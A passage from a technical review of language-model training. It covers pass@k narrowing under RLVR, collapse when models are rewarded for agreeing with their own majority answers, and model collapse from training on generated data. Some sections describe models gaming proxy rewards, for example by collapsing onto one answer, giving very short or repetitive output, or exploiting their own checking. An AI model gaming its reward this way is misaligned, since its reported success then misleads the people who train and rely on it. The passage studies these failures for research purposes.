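+(1 − w)^k above the threshold

−[1 − (1 − w)^k] below it

When a problem is solved on 5% of attempts, raising that rate to 100% adds 95 points to pass@1 but only about 4 points to pass@64. Lowering it to zero removes 5 points from pass@1 and 96 points from pass@64. A training run that raises the rate on some problems and lowers it on others can therefore gain heavily on pass@1 while losing on pass@64. The model assumes that rare solutions are lost and does not derive this from the training method.

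The experiments add little independent support. Averaged over three runs, pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems fell only from 69.1% to 68.3%, and on MATH500 it rose. Zhou reports much larger losses among problems that the starting model rarely solved, but the counts are inconsistent, with 201 problems lost in the full set and 654 in a subset of it. On both benchmarks, the first run's pass@1 and pass@256 are also identical to the figures Yue and colleagues had published for their model at step 150.

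*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more informative test, based on how quickly pass@k saturates. Raising a problem's success rate from zero to 1% lifts its pass@256 from zero to 92%. Raising the success rate from one in eight to certainty adds nothing measurable, because pass@256 is already almost 100%. If even one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, further training on it can hardly widen the range of problems the model can solve, but it can still concentrate probability on fewer answers and lower the success rate on other problems.

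A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. The share of problems on which at least seven of eight attempts succeeded grew from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later training was on problems the model had nearly mastered. Between the fifth and the last pass, the average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

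To find out which updates were harmful, Yuan, Chen and colleagues trained separate models on problems grouped by how many of eight attempts succeeded. Updating only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. Updating on problems with more successes lowered it, and the drop grew with the number of successes. Unlike GRPO, their method penalizes wrong answers even if the whole group is wrong. Training on the unsolved problems therefore only made the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for all other answers, including any rare correct one.

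The starting model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails in all eight attempts. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, about two in three groups of eight attempts will contain no success, but 256 attempts would almost certainly include one. The improvement may therefore come largely from making rare solutions more frequent.

They also counted gains and losses under standard training, using 976 problems from three held-out benchmarks. The starting model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of these problems. After training, the model could solve 38 of those 265 but could no longer solve 152 of the other 711. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that rarely solves a problem may succeed once in one test and never in the next. Counting only problems with at least five successes before training and none after, or the reverse, leaves 3 gains and 32 losses. The losses are well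 established, but there is little evidence that ordinary RLVR enabled the model to solve new problems.

The proposed method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives the most weight to problems with no successes in eight attempts and drops those with four or more. The table compares BBG with the starting model and with REINFORCE, a standard training method.

| Benchmark | Pass@1: start | Pass@1: BBG | Pass@256: start | Pass@256: REINFORCE | Pass@256: BBG |
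|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

BBG kept most of the improvement in pass@1 without the loss in pass@256, so RLVR does not have to narrow the range of answers. On the first three benchmarks, BBG only matched the starting model's range. Its 10-point gain on the fourth amounts to three problems out of 30 and comes from a single training run. Its pass@1 was also one to three points below that of the best alternative.

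Zhou recommends nearly the opposite, which is to train on problems the starting model solved at least once in eight attempts and tie the model to its original behaviour on the rest. That method also reportedly raised pass@256 above the starting model's, to 73.0% on Omni-MATH. Both approaches prevent training on easy problems from wiping out rare solutions, but Zhou's does so by protecting the hard problems from the effects of that training, while the other reduces the training itself. The two papers disagree about whether updates on partly solved problems are safe, and settling this would require a direct comparison on the same model.

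### The gains of heavily trained models

The strongest reason to doubt that RLVR mainly narrows a model is how much the leading reasoning models have improved. Yue and colleagues themselves call large-scale RLVR "the key driver" of the advance that produced OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. They note that DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on supervised examples. By 2026, AI models had proved mathematical results that had been open for decades and so had no existing solutions to imitate.

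Such results are hard to reconcile with the view that heavy training leaves a model able to solve fewer problems in practice. But they don't isolate the effect of RLVR, because the newest systems also have better starting models and use more computation on each problem. A fair test would give the starting model the same problems and the same number of attempts, as Yue and colleagues did with much smaller models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond its starting point.

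RLVR can produce large gains on hard problems even if it never teaches the model a new step. Suppose a proof requires 20 steps, and the starting model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the proof with probability 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, so the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is less than 1%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, a single attempt succeeds 36% of the time. The starting model could find the same proof, but would need tens of thousands of attempts. For a proof of 100 such steps, the starting model would need about 10²² attempts, and the trained model about 170.

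Narrowing can still make a long proof practically impossible. If one of the 20 steps needs an unusual idea, and training has cut the chance of producing that idea from 5% to almost zero, the proof will almost always fail even if the model gets the other 19 steps right every time.

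## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

RLVR needs a correct answer or a set of tests for every training problem, and for hard problems these are expensive or do not exist. One substitute is to reward a model for agreeing with itself. *TTRL* (2025) and Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained language models this way on mathematics. Each round has four steps:

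1. The model writes several answers to each problem, usually eight or more.
2. The commonest final answer becomes the *pseudo-label*, which stands in for the correct answer.
3. Every answer that matches the pseudo-label earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the next round starts from the changed model.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can work because its most common answer is usually right more often than a single answer is. But the proxy changes along with the model. A wrong answer is rewarded more often as it becomes more common, whereas a fixed reward model would give it the same score however often it appeared. Suppose a problem has one right and one wrong answer, and the model is rewarded for giving the majority answer among three samples. If the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, that answer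 is the majority 65% of the time. If it gives the wrong answer 80% of the time, that answer is the majority 90% of the time.

Any model that always gives the same answer to a given problem earns full reward, whether its answers are all correct or all "0". The result therefore depends on which of these outcomes the model reaches first in training.

### Early gains and later collapse

The most systematic study is *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 competition problems from the DAPO-17k dataset, with rewards based on a vote among eight of the model's answers to each problem. Early in training, its accuracy on three sets of contest problems matched or exceeded that of a model trained on the true answers. Accuracy later fell while the vote reward kept rising. The entropy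 of the model's outputs also fell faster than it did in training on the true answers.

Changing the training settings mostly changed when the model collapsed. With 32 answers in the vote, it collapsed within 180 steps. With 16, it collapsed within 220, and with eight or fewer it lasted a full pass through the data. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. With the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

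When the model was updated on one problem at a time, the collapse came within 20 steps. He et al. attribute this to rewards computed from an outdated version of the model. But this setting also makes 64 updates per step instead of one, or 1,280 in 20 steps, so the model may have gone through much the same process in fewer steps.

Shafayat and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model. On DAPO, accuracy roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training on true answers kept improving the model. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a brief improvement followed by a drop to near zero, below where the model started.

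In a run described in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base came to answer "1" to nearly every problem. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), another model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0.

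### Other rewards for confidence

He et al. compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's own probabilities. All five reward confidence in some form, but they failed in different ways.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the commonest final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
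| Probability | A high probability for the whole answer | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy of the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so using it as a reward favors short answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 20 tokens scores 0.12 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes that bias but rewards padding. Adding 300 repeated tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, to the 100-token answer raises its average log-probability from −0.105 to −0.034. These are ordinary flaws in a proxy, like a reward model's bias toward long answers. Majority voting doesn't favor any length because it counts only the final answer, so the fall in true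 performance when it is used as the reward needs a different explanation.

### Why one problem at a time predicts a plateau

He and colleagues prove that majority voting sharpens whatever the model already prefers. With an ideal update and a KL penalty of strength β, each round changes the odds of the majority answer as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. Real updates produce only part of this increase. If the majority answer never changes, the model eventually always gives the answer that was most common at the start.

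To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. The correctness of the model's most likely answer changed on only three, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model just became more confident.

If every problem behaved this way independently, final accuracy would equal the share of problems for which the model's most common answer was right at the start. That share is usually higher than the accuracy of single answers, so we would expect accuracy to rise and then level off.

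Training on many problems together can leave accuracy above or below this prediction. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by majority vote on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 contest. A majority vote among 1,024 of the starting model's answers was right 50.8% of the time, but single answers from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time. Other runs ended far below the predicted plateau. Both results are possible only if training on one problem changes the model's answers to others.

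*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the better-than-expected gains. All problems share the same parameters, so training on one also changes the model's output on the others. In a typical batch, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first training batch of a 4-billion-parameter model, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. The researchers calculated that the combined update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

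Wrong labels do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions, because they mostly cancel. Together, 256 unrelated errors push only about 16 times as hard as one, while 256 errors in the same direction push 256 times as hard. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, the expected update still pointed in the right direction, with a cosine of about 1 to the correct update. When they reversed the same share based on answer length, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% this way, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

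The errors from majority voting looked random, but the two training runs lasted only about 20 steps. Even in that time, training on true answers raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers on a standard mathematics test from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes raised it only to 77.2%. Over nine of the steps, the errors also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, so they shared a small component.

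### Small training sets

He et al. found that whether training collapses depends on the number of training problems. They trained on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each, with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Every run had the same number of updates, so longer training does not explain the collapse on larger subsets. The model saw each problem about 600 times in the smallest subset and about once in the largest.

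They suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model's answers to those problems and little else. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057 nats, about half as much as with 512 problems. In a harsher test, they chose 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model became confident in its wrong answers to these problems, yet its scores on two other contests improved.

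Training on a small set of problems is not always safe. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost all the pseudo-labels were wrong from the start, and the model's validation accuracy fell to zero as its answers converged.

### Why many problems can collapse together

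Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical account of the dependence on size. Each problem in the model has two possible answers, plus and minus. The probability of plus is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the problem's logit, and three samples vote. A sampled plus earns the reward if at least one of the other two samples is also plus, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². For a sampled minus the probability is 1 − p². The difference between these is 2p − 1, and the average push on the logit is

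F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is zero at p = 0.5 and otherwise goes toward whichever answer is already more common. It grows from 0.048 at p = 0.6 to a peak of 0.096 at p = 0.79, then shrinks as p approaches 1.

Now take N problems that share one parameter:

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ affects only problem i, v shifts every problem toward the same answer, and λ is the strength of this shared coupling. In a language model, v might be a general tendency to answer "0". Training changes each logit at a rate proportional to

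F(zᵢ)/N + λ² · (average of F over all problems)

Each uᵢ gets only its own problem's share of the training signal, but v collects signal from all of them.

Suppose half the problems lean toward plus and half toward minus, all with logits of size a. Their pushes on v cancel. If chance then shifts every logit by a small amount w toward plus, the plus problems have logits of a + w and the minus problems −a + w. The average push becomes

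½[F(a + w) − F(a − w)] ≈ F′(a) · w

where F′ is the slope of F. While the problems are still uncertain, with p between 0.21 and 0.79, this slope is positive and the shift reinforces itself. Once they are more confident than that, the slope is negative and the shift dies away.

The outcome is therefore a race. The shared shift grows at a rate that does not depend on N, while each problem becomes confident at a rate proportional to 1/N. A larger training set keeps problems uncertain for longer, which gives the shift more time to grow. By the time the problems leave the uncertain range, it has grown by a factor of about e^Λ, where

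Λ = λ² · N · ln(0.096/F(a))

In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely once Λ passed about 2.6, which means growth by a factor of about 13. The critical number of problems is then 2.6 / (λ² · ln(0.096/F(a))).

With a shared coupling of λ = 0.1 and an initial logit of a = 0.5, the preferred answer has a probability of 62%, F(a) is 0.0576 and the logarithm is 0.514. The critical number of problems is 2.6/(0.01 × 0.514), or about 506.

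| Problems, N | Λ | Growth of a small shared shift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 1.2 times |
| 128 | 0.66 | 1.9 times |
| 506 | 2.6 | 13 times |
| 2,048 | 10.5 | 37,000 times |

The last figure only indicates scale, since the problems would all have switched to one answer long before the shift grew that much. In the simulations, the preferred answer was right on 80% of problems at the start. The chance of collapse passed one half at about 536 problems. With fewer problems, accuracy stayed near 80%, the plateau that independent sharpening predicts. With more, the reward reached 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%, because every problem got the same answer.

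The critical number is similar to the boundary that He and colleagues found, between 128 and 512 problems, but the coupling of 0.1 is only illustrative. Doubling it would lower the critical number to about 126, and halving it would raise it to about 2,000. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so nobody knows what coupling would be realistic for them.

The theory also predicts that voting with more samples raises the critical number, whereas He and colleagues saw runs with more samples collapse earlier. Both can be true, because a run above the critical number may collapse faster even if that number is higher.

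### Tests on a small network

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Given six digits, the model had to predict whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training on correct labels, it was right on 82% to 92% of new inputs, depending on the version. Ding then trained it by majority vote.

One version of the network had no shared direction. It processed each input twice, the second time with the input's two halves swapped, and subtracted one result from the other, so any shift that affected all inputs equally canceled out. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared parameter to the same network, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause the collapse. In an ordinary network, collapse became more common as the training set grew, and accuracy in the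 collapsing runs fell from 82% to 50%.

The theory was much worse at predicting which runs would collapse. For each combination of network, settings and number of problems, Ding used measurements of the initial network to predict whether most runs would collapse. These predictions were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The predictions ranked the riskier runs higher but underestimated the risk of collapse. For one ordinary network, the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared shift, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. The theory does not allow for changes in the coupling between problems during training. The coupling changed in some networks, but only a little in the ordinary ones.

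Ding tested a remedy based on the theory by adding a bonus for keeping plus and minus equally common across each batch. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 runs collapsed onto a single answer, compared with seven of eight without it. Accuracy still fell to about 50%, because the network settled on a balanced pattern of answers unrelated to the sums. True performance can therefore collapse even when a model's answers vary from problem to problem.

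Some evidence from language models supports this. *Don't Peek at the Answer* used a method that kept the reward from directly reinforcing the tokens of the final answer, which should weaken a shared tendency to answer "1". Accuracy stayed close to that of training on true answers. *Co-rewarding* reduced collapse by checking votes on each question against votes on a rephrased version, while adding the rephrased questions to the training data did not solve the problem.

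### Removing the false labels

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong pseudo-labels cause the decline. They trained models in three ways: on true answers, on majority votes, and on majority votes with every wrong pseudo-label given zero weight. With ordinary voting, performance rose and then dropped quickly. Removing the wrong labels stabilized it. The pattern held for three sizes of Qwen3 and for Phi-4-mini, on mathematics and logic puzzles. In the ordinary runs, the accuracy of the votes was already falling before performance dropped sharply, as expected if training on wrong labels led to more wrong labels.

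This is strong evidence that the false labels drive the collapse, since the model still trained on its own majority answers whenever they were right. It is consistent with the finding that wrong labels do little harm early on, because unrelated errors cancel at first. Once many problems share the same wrong answer, their errors add up unless the wrong labels are removed. However, the experiment also reduced the amount of training data, and a comparison that removed equally many labels at random would have separated the two effects.

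Removing wrong labels explains the collapse, but it requires the true answers, so it isn't a way to train without them. Wang and colleagues also used true answers for a random 20% of problems and votes for the rest, but this did not prevent collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find when accuracy peaks. But that peak is lower than when the model is rewarded for matching true answers. The table shows the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for the best version of each Qwen3 model in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

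| Parameters | Before training | Majority vote, best version | True answers, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 14.9% | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| 4 billion | 14.7% | 32.0% | 41.1% |
| 8 billion | 25.4% | 36.5% | 44.6% |

### Checking answers against something outside the vote

He et al. expect rewards based on external verification to scale better. A program that runs code or checks a proof applies the same standard no matter how the model changes, so a wrong answer does not get a higher reward when the model gives it more often.

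Their own experiment used a weaker check. They trained two Qwen3 models on Countdown, the number puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues used to study cheating. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The model wrote a solution, then judged whether it was valid under a separate prompt, and this judgment was the reward. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but then recovered and stayed above 50%. The share of puzzles the model really solved kept rising, and it did much better than a model trained with the trajectory-level entropy reward.

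This judge was still the model itself, so the reward was external only in a loose sense. It also worked less reliably than a program would. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of the two checking prompts tested, while the version trained to follow instructions learned with both, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%. The experiment did not include majority voting on the same puzzles, a comparison that would have shown more directly how much the separate check helped.

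## Training successive models on generated data

Rewarding a model for its majority answers feeds its output back into the same model. Output also reaches later models, because developers train on text and images from the web, some of which earlier models generated. *Model collapse* is the degradation of successive models trained on data that earlier models generated. It differs from mode collapse, in which a single model's outputs narrow.

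### A bell curve fitted again and again

Suppose real data follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. The first model is a bell curve fitted to 100 real samples. We draw 100 new samples from this model, fit a second model to only those samples, and repeat.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of variance is the average squared distance from the samples' own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is a little too small. With n samples,

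expected new variance = old variance × (n − 1)/n

For n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each generation, to 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% after 100 generations.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, and the expected variance then stays at 1. In a typical run, the variance still drifts to zero because the errors multiply. Suppose each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one of each leaves 75% of the original variance, and ten of each leave about 6%. The average over all runs stays at 1 because a few runs end up with very large variances. The table shows the remaining variance for 100 samples per generation, where "typical" means the median run.

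| Generations | Maximum likelihood: average | Maximum likelihood: typical | Unbiased: average | Unbiased: typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 100% | 36% |
| 200 | 13% | 1.8% | 100% | 13% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 100% | 0.6% |

Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proves that with the unbiased estimate, the variance goes to zero with probability one unless the sample size grows fast enough. To prevent this, the sum of 1/Mᵢ over all generations must be finite, where Mᵢ is the number of samples in generation i. Increasing the sample size by 100 each generation is too slow, but increasing it in proportion to the square of the generation number is enough. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), biased estimates require even faster growth.

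Rare cases disappear first. If the mean stays the same and the variance falls to 37% of the original, values more than one original standard deviation from the mean become about 3 times rarer, and values more than three away become about 3,800 times rarer.

The same happens with separate categories. If each model copies the frequencies in a sample of 1,000 outputs from the previous one, a category with a 1% share has a 0.004% chance of being missing from the sample, but one with a 0.1% share has a 37% chance. The next model gives a missing category a probability of zero, so it never returns. Eventually only one category remains. Each category's chance of being the one left equals its original share, so a category that starts at 1% has a 99% chance of disappearing.

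### A proxy without a reward

Each model in the chain is trained to fit the previous model's output, which stands in for the real distribution. This proxy and the true objective can diverge much as they do in overoptimization. If a model's variance falls to 37% of the original while its mean stays the same, its average loss on its own samples falls from 1.42 to 0.92 nats, because narrower data are easier to predict. Its loss on real data rises from 1.42 to 1.78 nats.

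Model collapse, however, involves no search for high scores. It requires no reward, judge or exploit, and the decline comes entirely from accumulated random sampling errors. True performance also need not rise before it falls. Model collapse is therefore evidence that errors compound and the tails of the distribution disappear when models train on other models' output. It is not evidence of reward hacking, and it does not explain why true performance peaks and then falls during a single training run against a fixed reward model.

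### The first experiments with language models

The best-known study is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the tails of the original distribution, from late collapse, in which the model's distribution looks little like the original and often has much less variance.

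Fine-tuning the 125-million-parameter language model OPT-125m on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average loss, so lower is better. The fine-tuned model then read each 64-token block of the training text and wrote the 64 tokens to follow it. The next generation of the model trained on these continuations.

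Later generations had higher perplexity on real text. Their output contained more and more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training set, performance declined only slightly.

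This experiment measured more than sampling error, because the models produced their continuations with beam search, which looks for the most probable text instead of drawing text at random. Beam search discards unlikely text in every generation of models, even with unlimited samples.

The measured decline was also limited. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that perplexity on real text rose at first, then dropped and leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Even the top of this range, about 51, is well below the perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning.

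### Replacing data or keeping it

The bell-curve example discards all earlier data in each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding each generation's output to the earlier data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The loss on test stories rose over the generations when new data replaced the old, but stayed the same or fell when the data accumulated.

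Because accumulation also gives later models more data, the researchers ran a control in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained only newly generated text. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so keeping the original data mattered. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in these experiments, which makes the stories unusually easy for small models to learn.

The mathematics of fitting a straight-line model explains the difference. Count the squared error from fitting the first batch as 1. With replacement, each generation adds fresh noise of the same size, so the error after k generations is k. With accumulation, the k-th batch makes up only 1/k of the data. Its noise moves the fit by about 1/k as much and adds 1/k² to the squared error. The total is

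1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

If the data grow at the same rate but are all newly generated, the k-th generation adds 1/k, and the sum of these terms has no upper limit.

| Generations | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The 2 in the first column matches an older result, cited in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), that estimates from one round of synthetic data have twice the variance of estimates from the real data.

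Accumulating data did not prevent every loss. A face generator's test error kept rising slowly, and its pictures still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an experiment with a different image model and a much smaller dataset, in which performance deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated.

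### An error that more data cannot remove

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) show in *Strong Model Collapse* that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data may eventually stop helping.

Their basic case is also a linear model. Suppose real data follow one rule and synthetic data follow a slightly different one, and a share p of the training data is synthetic. With unlimited data, the fitted rule is a weighted average of the two, so it misses the real rule by p times the gap between them. The squared error that remains is

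p² × D

where D is the error of a model trained on synthetic data alone. With real data only, the error would keep falling toward zero.

This floor is a quarter of D when the synthetic share is 50%, a hundredth of D at 10%, and a ten-thousandth at 1%. A developer might never have enough data to notice the floor at 1%. Dohmatob and colleagues also find that poor synthetic data can harm larger models more, although beyond a certain size the effect can reverse.

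The two sides partly disagree about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term in their theory for an error that grows without limit over the generations, so an error that levels off at 1.64 times its first value does not count as collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues use it for an error that stops falling as the dataset grows, even after a single generation.

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same graph, which showed a face generator's error doubling by the fifth generation and then leveling off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because it counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser's team concluded that accumulating data had prevented collapse, because the error stayed bounded. Schaeffer was on Gerstgrasser's team, so he is not a neutral reviewer, but the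 difference in definitions is clear from the papers themselves.

The theories disagree partly over definitions and partly because they assume different flaws in the synthetic data. In the accumulation theory, each model's error comes from limited samples, so larger batches shrink it. In the other theory, synthetic data follow a wrong rule, which more data does not correct. A real generator probably has both kinds of error. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) takes a position between the two. In its statistical model, training only on generated data always ends in collapse, but training on a mixture of real and generated data can keep the model close to the original distribution if the amount of generated data is limited.

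### How little real data is enough

Web data keep gaining new human work, but developers cannot reliably separate it from model output. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this case for the bell curve. Each round adds a batch of new samples, some real and some from the current model, and the next model is fitted to everything so far without knowing which is which. They prove that the fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when

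Σ (1 − αₜ) · nₜ / Nₜ₊₁ = ∞

Here αₜ is the expected share of generated samples in round t's batch, nₜ is the size of the batch, and Nₜ₊₁ is the total number of samples after the batch is added. Each term is the share of all the data so far that is new real samples.

With batches of equal size, nₜ/Nₜ₊₁ is roughly 1/t. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the model converges. The model converges even if the real share shrinks to zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. A share of 1/ln(t + 2) does, but 1/√t shrinks too fast. With no new real data, the model never converges, but the mean squared error of its estimated average stays between one and two times its initial value.

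Convergence can be extremely slow. As long as less than half of each batch is generated, the error falls at the same rate as with real data alone. Above half, halving the error takes 2^(1/(2(1 − α))) times as much data, where α is the generated share of each batch. This is 32 times as much when the share is 90%, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%. The error can also rise before it falls, so an experiment that lasts only a few generations can look like the start of a collapse. In an example with 20 real samples at the start and batches of 10, the error first rises by 25% when the generated share is 90%, and by 62% at 99%.

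This result is consistent with the floor of p² × D because the synthetic samples here come from the current model, so they improve as it does, and a bell curve can represent the real data perfectly. If the generator had a permanent flaw, the floor would apply again. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for networks of models that learn from each other. A model trained entirely on synthetic data need not collapse if all of that data comes from a stable source.

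Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With any fixed share of new real images, quality stayed better than the first model's. With no new real images, quality never improved, but its decline was bounded. When most of the new images were generated rather than real, quality eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict. They suggest that a larger model or better training might remove this plateau.

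### Mixing ratios in practice

The largest experiment on mixtures covers only one generation. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text, either by rephrasing web pages or by writing new textbook chapters from keywords and outlines. The researchers measured the trained models' loss on 15 sets of held-out human text.

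Rephrased text did no harm at the scales tested. At large data budgets, training on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Rephrased text on its own gave no speed-up. Textbook chapters on their own were clearly worse than web text. A mixture with one third textbooks became better than web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds remained worse.

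The difference likely arises because a rephrased page keeps the subject matter of a human document, while a generated textbook chapter contains only what the generator has learned and tends to produce. The harm from synthetic data therefore depends on its content as well as its share. High synthetic shares also harmed larger models more, as Dohmatob and colleagues predict for models below the size at which the effect reverses.

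A smaller study found that performance falls at a lower synthetic share. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models fine-tuned on their own unfiltered output performed stably up to a synthetic share of 20%, with losses of 8% to 15% beyond 30%. This evidence is weaker because the paper reports that calibration worsens two to three generations before accuracy does, although its experiments ran for at most three generations, and because it misdescribes Shumailov's work as a study of image generation. Even if its figures are right, they apply to raw output in fine-tuning, and 30% is close to the best share that Kang and colleagues found for rephrased text in pretraining.

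### From new images to copies

Shrinking variance is a poor measure of how quickly an image generator deteriorates. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, trained a series of generators on CIFAR-10, each on its predecessor's output alone. They measured the distance from each generated image to the most similar image in the training set. Early models produced new images, but the average distance fell almost exponentially over the generations, and later models could only copy their training images.

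The number of training images stayed the same, but their entropy dropped sharply as they gathered into many tight clusters. The clusters still covered roughly the same range, so overall variance is a poor measure of the change. Across dataset sizes and generations, the entropy of the training set had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the average distance. The correlation with variance was much weaker. A single bell curve cannot show this kind of collapse because it has only one cluster.

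Shi and colleagues then chose a high-entropy subset of training images from a pool of real and generated ones. Training on this subset slowed the shift to copying and improved the quality and variety of later images. Selection by a score can therefore counteract model collapse if the score favors what the process would otherwise lose.

### When a score selects the data

Developers often select generated data for quality, not variety. STaR, a method for improving reasoning, trains a model only on its own solutions that reach the right answer. With such selection, model collapse and proxy optimization can occur together, and the data can narrow much faster than it does through sampling error. Keeping only the top-scoring half of a bell curve leaves 1 − 2/π, or 36%, of the original variance. Unselected copying with 100 samples per generation takes about 100 generations to narrow the data that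 much.

The earlier example of answer length shows how the two processes interact. True quality was 10x − x², with x in hundreds of words, so it peaked at 500 words. The starting answers averaged 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50, and the proxy preferred longer answers. Suppose in each round we generate a very large number of answers, keep the longer half, and fit a new bell curve to their lengths. In a second version, we also restore the standard deviation to 50 after each round, for instance by making the sampling more random.

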